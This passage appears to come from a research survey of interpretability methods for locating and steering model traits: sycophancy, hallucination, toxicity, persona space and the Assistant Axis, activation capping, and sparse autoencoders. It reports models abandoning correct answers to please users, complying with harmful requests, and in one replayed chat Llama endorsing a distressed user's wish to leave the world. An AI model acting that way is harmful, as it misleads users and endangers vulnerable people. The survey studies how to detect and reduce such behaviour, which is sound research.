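| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Residual-stream probe | 46.9% | 39.0% |
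| MLP probe | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Attention-head probes | 53.6% | 49.3% |

Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked best in both models. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama, but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. The simple prompt worked almost as well in Llama, and it also made first answers more accurate in both models.

The comparison shows that near-perfect detection in one place was a bad guide to where steering would work. It does not show that the residual stream is a poor place to steer sycophancy, because Genadi and colleagues steered with probe weights, and Sadeghi and Becker's experiments suggest that good detectors often make weak steering vectors. Vennemeyer and colleagues used differences in means and did change agreement through the residual stream.

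The heads that steered best also attended heavily to the user's words of doubt, which suggests a mechanism. Consistent with this, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the user's opinion reaches the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves its answer, and then biases the retrieval. Disabling the heads involved substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

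Other researchers use "sycophancy" to mean deference to an expert. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave models multiple-choice questions and a wrong answer asserted by a fictional authority. They estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the model's choice, and found that in sycophantic answers the assertion contributed more than the authority's credentials. A steering vector built from the most influential words lowered the sycophancy rate from 96% to 25% in the strongest case.

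With four options, however, a model that guessed at random would also match the authority 25% of the time, so that figure alone does not show that the steered model returned to the right answers. Nguyen and colleagues also counted every wrong answer that matched the authority's claim, including answers to questions the model might have got wrong anyway. Their examples therefore mix deference with ignorance, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues took care to exclude ignorance.

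### Hallucination: inventing, not knowing and believing something false

People use "hallucination" for several kinds of error, and a set of examples may contain any mixture of them. A model may lack a piece of knowledge and invent a specific answer instead of answering that it doesn't know. It may also have learned a false association, which it recalls much as it would recall a fact. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) identified a third case, in which a model has the required knowledge but still answers wrongly, and found this to be common across models and datasets.

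*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that predict confident errors. The study sampled ten answers to each question from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. This removes occasional slips, but it does not separate invention from false belief, because a model could repeat either ten times. The study then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output at the answer tokens. A logistic classifier with a penalty on its weights used these measurements to select a small set of predictive neurons, usually fewer than one in a thousand.

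These "H-Neurons" identified wrong answers to new TriviaQA questions with 70–84% accuracy in six models, compared with 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. Questions about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary medicine, test more directly whether a model invents answers, because it is unlikely to have learned anything about them. On these questions, accuracy reached 96.7% in Llama-3.3-70B but was only 43.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than chance. It was 91.1% in Mistral-7B, but random neurons reached 80.9%. The H-Neurons also identify invented answers in most of the models, but not reliably.

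When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-Neurons, the models became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The increases were not always steady; in Gemma-3-4B, for instance, sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy requests even when the result is false or unsafe. Their choice of examples may partly explain this result, because they excluded every case in which the model admitted ignorance and kept only questions it answered. The neurons may therefore have more to do with readiness to answer than with whether the answer is true.

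*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) seems at first to find a single hallucination direction. The researchers ran three models on prepared answers, some factual and some hallucinated. Projecting activations onto the difference in means gave an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a logistic probe that used every dimension. Removing the difference in means reduced detection to chance.

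That fall is almost guaranteed for any behaviour, because removing the difference in means gives the two classes the same average and leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to separate them by. It is therefore not evidence that the model has one direction for hallucination in general, and the directions from the three datasets were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.12. Lee, Seo and Lim also tested a direction learned from prepared answers on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself, where its AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The prepared answers capture how a model represents a false statement that it reads, which may have little to do with what happens when it generates one.

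*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that most benchmarks obtain false answers by prompting a language model to produce them, so a detector can pick up traces of that prompt instead of the hallucination. A persona vector for hallucination carries a similar risk, because its positive examples come from a model that was prompted to make things up and might otherwise have answered correctly.

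Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated missing knowledge from false association more directly. They had models complete factual sentences. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person called Brenda Johnston might still give her birthplace as Portland. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago is probably relying on a strong association between the two names that doesn't answer this question.

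The researchers sorted the errors by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated. Otherwise it counted as unassociated, meaning that the model had relied little on what it had learned about the name. In Llama-3-8B, existing detectors recognised unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, but associated ones with only 0.48–0.69. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the unassociated errors and 33% of the associated ones.

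This result follows partly from the sorting method, which defines associated errors as those that depend on the name about as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues recognised the problem and also altered the activations at the name and at the last token, which they had not used for sorting. Associated errors still resembled correct answers. They suggest that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that a model can recall a falsehood in the same way as a truth. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion from sentence embeddings, where the angles between embeddings did not separate correct answers from factual errors within the right general subject.

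Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes in the experiment, but they were concentrated on well-known subjects. Users probably ask about those most often, so a detector that works well on obscure facts could miss a larger share of the errors they encounter.

Two kinds of hallucination can also appear to share a direction at some layers but not at others. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) compared obvious hallucinations with elusive ones in models that process both images and text. The two directions had low similarity in early layers and became steadily more similar in deeper ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly the reverse for the two kinds of agreement, so results from a single layer can be misleading for both hallucination and agreement.

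### Toxicity: recognising it and producing it

Finding toxicity in a model's activations does not show that the model is disposed to produce it. A model that moderates comments, for example, has to represent toxic content without writing any. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated how much representing toxicity can differ from producing it. The researchers trained a probe that recognised toxic online comments with over 94% accuracy, and used it to look for the parts of the MLPs responsible for toxic output.

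An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n

The vectors v_i are part of the model's weights, and the coefficients m_i depend on the input x. The researchers found the 500 vectors most closely aligned with the toxicity probe and set their coefficients to zero. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

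The remaining vectors can combine to replace the deleted ones. Suppose an MLP has a vector (0, 1) in the toxic direction and two others, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), that aren't close to it. Deleting (0, 1) achieves little, because subtracting (1, −0.5) from (1, 0.5) gives (0, 1) again. Projecting the toxic direction out of every vector turns both of the others into (1, 0), and no combination of those can produce (0, 1).

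Duan and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole subspace. Their method, GLOSS, starts with 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer, it subtracts the MLP outputs for the non-toxic sentences from those for the toxic ones and finds the main directions in which the differences vary. It then converts each direction into the words it most promotes and scores it by how many are on a list of bad words. The method keeps the high-scoring directions from all layers and combines them, again with principal component analysis, into a set of orthogonal directions u_1 to u_r. Finally, it edits the output weights W of the MLPs permanently:

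W_clean = (I − P) W, where P = u_1u_1ᵀ + … + u_ru_rᵀ

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies inside the toxic subspace, so multiplying by I − P removes that part. The edited MLPs can no longer write anything into the subspace, though attention still can.

The next table gives the results before and after the edit. The two toxicity scores come from different sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a lower score is better. For fluency, a higher score is better.

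| Model | Toxicity (Real) | Toxicity (Polyglo) | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 → 0.253 | 0.614 → 0.134 | 10.60 → 11.38 | 5.41 → 5.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 → 0.214 | 0.552 → 0.242 | 9.67 → 10.14 | 5.59 → 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 → 0.245 | 0.643 → 0.161 | 9.71 → 11.16 | 5.44 → 5.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 → 0.228 | 0.459 → 0.215 | 15.76 → 17.37 | 5.40 → 4.94 |

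Removing the chosen subspace cut toxicity by roughly half or more and reduced fluency by about 1% in Qwen3-8B and up to 9% in Gemma. Removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity almost unchanged and raised perplexity further in all four models, to 13.83 in Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that the chosen subspace matters for toxic output. It is less clear that the method is better than the alternatives in practice, because having Qwen3-8B examine its own output gave toxicity scores of 0.243 and 0.142 with almost no effect on perplexity.

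The list of bad words probably biases the subspace towards swearing, so the edit may miss contempt that is expressed politely, although another measure of toxicity could replace the list. The sentence pairs capture how the model processes toxic text it reads, but removing the resulting subspace also changed what it wrote. Recognition and production evidently overlap in that subspace, even though the 500 individual vectors closest to the probe had little influence. If an edited model is also used for moderation, it is worth checking that it can still recognise abuse.

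### One direction, a subspace or several behaviours

Of the three behaviours, toxicity looks most like a subspace. Duan and colleagues found several distinct toxic directions that recur across layers, and removing more dimensions reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity. So far, these findings mostly concern crude language, in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Sycophancy seems to be several behaviours. Praise and agreement have separate directions and respond to separate interventions. One direction is nearly enough to cover agreement on both facts and opinions in Gemma-3-12B-IT, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needs at least two. The modes based on motive look more like overlapping subspaces with a common axis, but the evidence that they are distinct behaviours is weaker, since the probes may have detected the prompts rather than the behaviours. A map with a single entry for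 sycophancy would still be useful for roughly reducing agreement and flattery, but it would need narrower entries, such as "accepts a false claim after the user objects", to avoid suppressing justified agreement.

Hallucination is even less unified. It can look like a single direction within one dataset, but that direction may fail on another dataset or on the model's own answers. Missing knowledge seems to leave a usable signal, and the H-Neurons may reflect a tendency to answer anyway. A false belief may leave no signal, because the model would represent it the same way as a fact. A developer would have to check the answer against an outside source to catch that kind of error.

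## Placing many traits on one map

Finding directions one at a time does not show how they relate to each other. Researchers therefore compute vectors for dozens or hundreds of characters and traits in the same model and look for a few axes that account for most of the differences. Some of the resulting maps show where characters lie in activation space, while others show how strongly a model expresses each trait with and without steering.

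### From 275 roles to a persona space

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of a frontier model, they listed 275 roles, ranging from consultant and tutor to ghost and leviathan. They also produced five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Each model also answered the questions as itself.

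A judge model sorted the responses by how fully they expressed the role. In full role-play the model never mentions being an AI, while in partial role-play it still identifies as one but shows some of the role's attributes. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and kept every average based on at least ten responses. One role could produce two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total. A role vector is a single average, unlike a persona vector, so it marks a position in activation space.

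The researchers then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the roles vary along them. Suppose a map has a consultant at (3, 0), a ghost at (−3, 0), a caregiver at (0, 2) and a hacker at (0, −2). The variance, or average squared distance from the centre, is 4.5 along the horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical one. The first component is therefore the horizontal axis, which explains 4.5/6.5, or 69%, of the total variance.

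In the real data, 4 components explained 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the result a persona space. The space has few dimensions partly because of the averaging. Every role answered the same questions, so averaging cancels out most of what depends on the question and leaves mainly what depends on the character.

Lu and colleagues analysed the activations for 18,777 assistant responses from a public collection of ordinary chats. The components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in these activations, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

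Persona space therefore covers at most about a third of the variation in normal use, so it is far from an atlas in the mathematical sense. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because a small change in activations could separate an honest answer from a dishonest one. If a model invented a citation in its usual helpful tone, its activations might hardly move within persona space, and a developer would need other directions to detect the invention.

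The three models have separate activation spaces, so Lu and colleagues could not compare their components directly. Instead, they measured how closely each role aligned with a component in each model, and correlated those values between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end of this component, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other.

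After the first, the components were less similar across models. The second ran roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals in both Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two, but Gemma's was different. The third components of Qwen and Llama had a correlation of only 0.56, and neither resembled Gemma's. Lu and colleagues labelled these components by looking at the roles at each end, and put question marks after several labels.

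Next they located the default assistant, the character a model plays when nobody assigns it a role. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles, it lay 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The analysis had used only the role vectors, so nothing in the method forced the default assistant to the edge.

### The Assistant Axis

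This result led Lu and colleagues to define a direction from other characters towards the assistant:

v = (average default activation) − (average of the fully role-playing vectors)

The difference in means, called the Assistant Axis, had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first principal component at the middle layer of all three models. The Assistant Axis is safer to use on a new model, because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. For example, in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of the three models, the default assistant was not at either end of the first component.

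Steering gives some evidence that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave the models roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked them who they were. Qwen normally replied that it was a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it often invented a human name and birthplace, while Gemma more often claimed a nonhuman identity. Strong steering made Gemma's and Llama's replies mystical and theatrical. The far end of the axis therefore seems to be a mixture of non-assistant identities and styles, and which of them appears depends on the model.

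The axis also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so random variation explains little of the gap between the English and Swahili axes.

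Languages with a larger share of web pages had axes more similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.62 despite being among the most common languages online. All the prompts were machine translations. The model played its roles fully in only 38% of responses in the rarest languages, against 82% in the most common ones. The English axis is a reasonable approximation for Spanish, but relying on it for Swahili would be unwise.

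### Drift during conversations

Researchers can also track a model's projection on the axis from one turn to the next. Lu and colleagues had frontier models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three models stayed mostly within their normal range when helping with code. They moved well away from the assistant end when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about the nature of AI. Writing tasks caused little movement, except that Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice.

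The model's position depended more on the user's latest message than on a gradual drift. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and used it to predict the model's next projection. The messages accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the response landed, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away from it. Because a user's message depends on what came before, these results do not rule out a gradual effect of the whole conversation.

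Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found evidence of such an effect in the setting that had looked safest. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly real programming work, and tested 23 models on one with 1,242 user turns. At 12 points they copied the session and, in the copy, asked the model a short unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

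A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. In 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. The gap often appeared by the first measurement and did not keep growing. Since the final question was identical in both conditions, the difference must come from the earlier text. Other real sessions had a similar effect, so it was not specific to this session's history.

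This drift is fairly mild, since a model that names Python as its favourite language has done nothing harmful. Ding and colleagues measured only the text, so the activations may not have moved along the Assistant Axis. But their results suggest that 15 simulated turns are too few to show that coding keeps a model in character.

A model can also leave the assistant role without becoming dangerous. Lu and colleagues compared a model's projection while it played each role with how often it then answered harmful questions. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the likelihood of harmful responses depended on the character. In their example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

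A single projection cannot distinguish two such characters, just as the shared sycophancy axis could not distinguish the motives for agreeing. An alarm based on it would usefully warn a developer that the model had left its usual role, but the developer would need a second direction to identify the role it had taken on.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to stop models from straying too far. Ordinary steering would push every activation towards the assistant, including those already there. Their method, activation capping, changes only activations whose projection is below a chosen floor τ:

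h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. Then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3v to the activation and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and the activation stays the same.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto v. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a projection of 5. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same, so the cap preserves any differences between an angel and a demon in that part.

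To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues calculated the projections of 912,000 responses in which the models had acted as themselves, played roles or shown various traits. They tried several floors, and the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. The average default response was also near this level, so the cap probably raises the projections of many ordinary responses slightly. Capping one layer was not enough, and the best settings covered layers 46–53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56–71 of Llama's 80.

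Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses to 1,100 adversarial prompts by nearly 60%. Without capping, the models had responded harmfully to 65–89% of such prompts, so a reduction of that size would still leave a rate of roughly 26–35%. The researchers tested whether capping made the models less capable, using four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Overall performance stayed about the same, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

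They chose the best settings using the same evaluations they reported, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They also replayed several troubling conversations with those settings. In one, Llama had endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where a cap would be most likely to do damage because a user may legitimately want the model to sound like someone else. In Yoo and colleagues' study, the average default activation in all 30 non-English languages fell below the floor calibrated on English. A developer who applied the English cap to every language would also alter normal answers in those 30, most strongly in the languages with the least text online.

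### Sorting 53 traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues map 53 traits by how strongly a model shows each one and how much steering adds to it. The coordinates therefore describe behaviour rather than positions in activation space. The traits come from four domains: 17 for clinicians, such as empathy and premature reassurance; 19 generic ones, such as sycophancy and sarcasm; 8 for primary-school teaching, such as patience; and 9 for AI agents, such as resourcefulness.

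The first coordinate, B, is the average trait score without steering, on the judge's scale from 0 to 100. The second, Δ, is the average gain when the steering strength α rises from 0 to 2.5:

Δ = (1/|L|) Σ_{ℓ in L} (s_{ℓ, 2.5} − s_{ℓ, 0})

L is the set of layers tested and s is the score at a given layer and strength. Zeng and colleagues sort the traits as follows:

- Natural: B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
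- Steerable: B is below 70, Δ is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with α in at least one layer.
- Intractable: B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the standard procedure produces no usable direction.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| Generic (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
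| Primary teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because they leave out "evil", for which the standard procedure found no direction. The two models differ most on generic traits. Qwen has many that are weak by default but easy to amplify, while gpt-oss-20b has more that are already strong or hard to steer. Exaggeration was the most steerable trait in both models, with gains of 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss-20b.

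Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from a model's default behaviour. The scale makes some of this unavoidable, since a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points and must count as natural however well its direction works. The questions for agentic traits also include a task, and almost any competent answer looks resourceful or goal-oriented. Steering away from natural traits would better test whether their directions matter, because their scores have room to fall.

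The label "intractable" can be misleading too, because Δ averages over layers and most layers are poor places to steer. If steering raised a trait by 40 points at one of five layers and did nothing at the others, Δ would be 8 and the trait would count as intractable. The rules also don't classify traits with a high baseline and a gain above 10. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b is one such trait, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, and Zeng and colleagues treat it as steerable.

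Moving the baseline threshold to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 per model, almost a fifth. The agentic traits remained almost entirely natural throughout, and Qwen still had more steerable generic traits than gpt-oss-20b, so these broad patterns are more reliable than the label of any one trait.

### What happens when two traits combine

If traits were independent coordinates, a developer could add two vectors and get both traits. *PERSONA* describes personality traits as approximately orthogonal directions that can be added and subtracted. Its method scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning.

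Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on all 171 pairs of their 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 with α = 2.5. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its maximum when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20 points.

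| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Only 64 of the 171 pairs combined cleanly. No pair with a natural trait was destructive, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that natural traits act as anchors. But Qwen has only three natural traits in this domain, so each of those 51 pairs includes at least one of the same three. The anchoring effect may be real, but these pairs are much weaker evidence for it than 51 independent tests would be.

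Destructive pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones, so on average their directions were not opposed. "Angry" and "evil" were destructive together, although they hardly seem contradictory. The combined push may have been too strong. Each vector was already at the highest strength tested, and the sum of two equally long vectors is about 1.4 times as long as each one if they are at right angles, and nearly 1.6 times as long at a cosine of 0.24. Repeating the pairs at lower strengths would help to separate real interference from the effect of pushing the model too hard.

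The results show that a cosine near zero between two trait vectors is not enough to predict that the traits will combine. This does not refute *PERSONA*, which used different traits and adjusted its vectors to the context.

### How the lists and the judge shape the map

The first component of a map depends on which characters are on the list. In the tiny map above, the main axis ran from consultant to ghost. Adding three more caregivers at (0, 2) and three more hackers at (0, −2) reduces the horizontal variance to 1.8 and raises the vertical variance to 3.2. The main axis now runs from caregiver to hacker, although none of the original roles has moved. Lu and colleagues' list contains many fantastical beings, which may partly explain why the largest difference is between them and office workers.

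They partly tested this by rerunning the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles. The first component again had assistant-like traits, such as conscientious and calm, at one end and traits such as flippant and bitter at the other. This makes the axis more credible, although the same frontier model had helped to write both lists. Yoo and colleagues used a random sample of only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their English axis still had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. The axis evidently does not depend on a few unusual roles, but a random sample would share any bias in the full list.

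*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used a list of traits from another source and produced a map with different labels. The list came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Geng and colleagues extracted a direction for each of 385 scales from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The first component explained 37% of the variance and ran from traits such as ignorant, lazy and vague to knowledgeable, diligent and precise. The second explained 22% and ran from cold to warm. Geng and colleagues call these components intellectual competence and social warmth, two dimensions that psychologists had already found in people's impressions of each other.

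This map doesn't include an assistant, but its first component could be much the same pattern under a different label, since a diligent, precise and knowledgeable character is somewhat like an assistant. The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it seems. Testing this would require using both lists in one model and comparing the directions.

The choice of prompts also affects how closely the model appears to match human ratings. Geng and colleagues compared how the scales relate to each other in the model and in the human ratings, and found a correlation of 0.77. Their prompts named characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on each scale. On a matched set of 220 scales, the correlation was 0.78 with the names and 0.64 without them. Naming a character also brings in that character's other traits, and the human ratings reflect the same combinations, so 0.64 is probably the better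 estimate of what the model has learned about the traits themselves.

The judge affects each map differently. In the maps by Lu and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, the judge only decides which responses to keep, and the activations determine the positions. But Lu and colleagues' judge counted a response as full role-play only if the model did not present itself as an AI. The Assistant Axis must therefore partly reflect whether the model presents itself as an AI, along with any deeper difference in character. Geng and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 73% of responses, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (76%), which seems adequate for a coarse filter.

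Both coordinates on the 53-trait map are the judge's scores, so any bias in the judge shifts the traits' positions. Random error is a smaller concern. For the 22 traits with detailed records, scores typically varied by about 15 points between answers, and each average covered about 200 answers. If those answers were independent, the average would be uncertain by only about 1 point. A consistent bias does not shrink with more answers, and gpt-oss-20b may favour its own answers. *PERSONA* found an average correlation of 0.91 between its judge and three human experts, so a careful check against people can be reassuring. But correlation would not reveal a judge that scored every answer 10 points too high, and on a map with a fixed threshold of 70, that error could cause an intractable trait to be classed as natural.

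*Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space "promising but still limited", because it came from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. Geng and colleagues have since added a second list and a fourth model, and found a similarly compact space. These studies did not test whether the largest current models have one too, and Lu and colleagues left out reasoning models, whose personas may shift during reasoning.

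## Finding out what an unlabelled direction means

The methods so far mostly start from a behaviour someone has already named. Even the persona space of Lu and colleagues came from a list of roles, and they still had to guess at labels for most of its components. An auditor also needs to start from an activation or a direction and find a name for it, because the behaviour that matters may be one nobody thought to list. That name can be wrong, so each method needs a test that a wrong name would fail.

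### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Models seem to represent many more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because concepts lie along directions that overlap slightly. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). This projects to 1 on the first direction and −0.5 on the other two, so a rule that ignores negative projections correctly identifies the first concept as the only one present. When the first two concepts are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which projects to only 0.5 on each of their directions. When all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

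A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts from the mixture. Its input is a single activation h. An encoder computes a strength f_i for each feature, and a decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, e_i is the vector that detects feature i, d_i is the direction the feature adds, and b_i and c are constants. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. For instance, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rewrites 768-dimensional activations using 6,144 features, with at most 8 active at any token. e_i and d_i can differ for the same reason that the best detector of "cat" differed from the cat arrow.

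The result is a numbered list of features without names. To label one, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a language model some documents that activate the feature and some that don't, and asks it to describe the feature. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature activates on various documents. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a test in which a language model writes new sentences to fit the description. These sentences should activate the feature strongly.

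The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature responds to French recipes but its label is "French text". New French sentences about law or football won't activate it, which shows that the label is too broad. Now suppose the feature responds to all French text but its label is "French recipes". Every new French recipe will activate it, so the label will pass even though it is too narrow. To catch that error, a tester has to collect other passages that activate the feature and count how many of them fit the label.

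Even a label that passes both tests describes only what activates the feature, which may be a poor guide to what the feature does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried to change which verb GPT-2 preferred by copying the strengths of five features from one sentence to another. This worked on none of 512 prompts with standard features, and 9% of the time with the most successful alternative set. Five features may be too few, but a developer could not have learned this from the labels. The list may also lack a feature for the concept that matters, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that such gaps are hard to predict.

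### The Jacobian lens

Every language model has a set of labelled directions at its final layer. These are the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final activation by this matrix to score possible next tokens. An older method called the logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. This works well near the end of the model, but less well further back, where the model may represent the same concept along different directions.

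Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes very slightly. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′. The average is over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. If we leave out a rescaling step, the token scores for an activation h at layer ℓ are W_U J_ℓ h, so each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at that layer labelled with a token.

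For example, suppose the final layer scores "soccer" along (0, 1) and "violin" along (1, 0), and that

J_ℓ = [0, 1; 2, 0]

The logit lens decodes an earlier activation of (1, 0) as "violin". Multiplying this activation by J_ℓ gives (0, 2), so the J-lens gives "soccer" a score of 2 and "violin" a score of 0. At layer ℓ, the direction for "soccer" is (2, 0).

Averaging across prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt. The J-lens doesn't involve training a second network. The tuned lens, a related method, trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer instead of showing the intermediate steps.

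Researchers can test the labels on two directions by swapping the concepts in the model's activations. If a label is wrong, the swap should fail to change the output as the label predicts. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens just before the answer, and exchanging the soccer and rugby components of the activations made the model answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five candidates 88% of the time. Some of this success is expected, because the method selects directions for their effect on output words.

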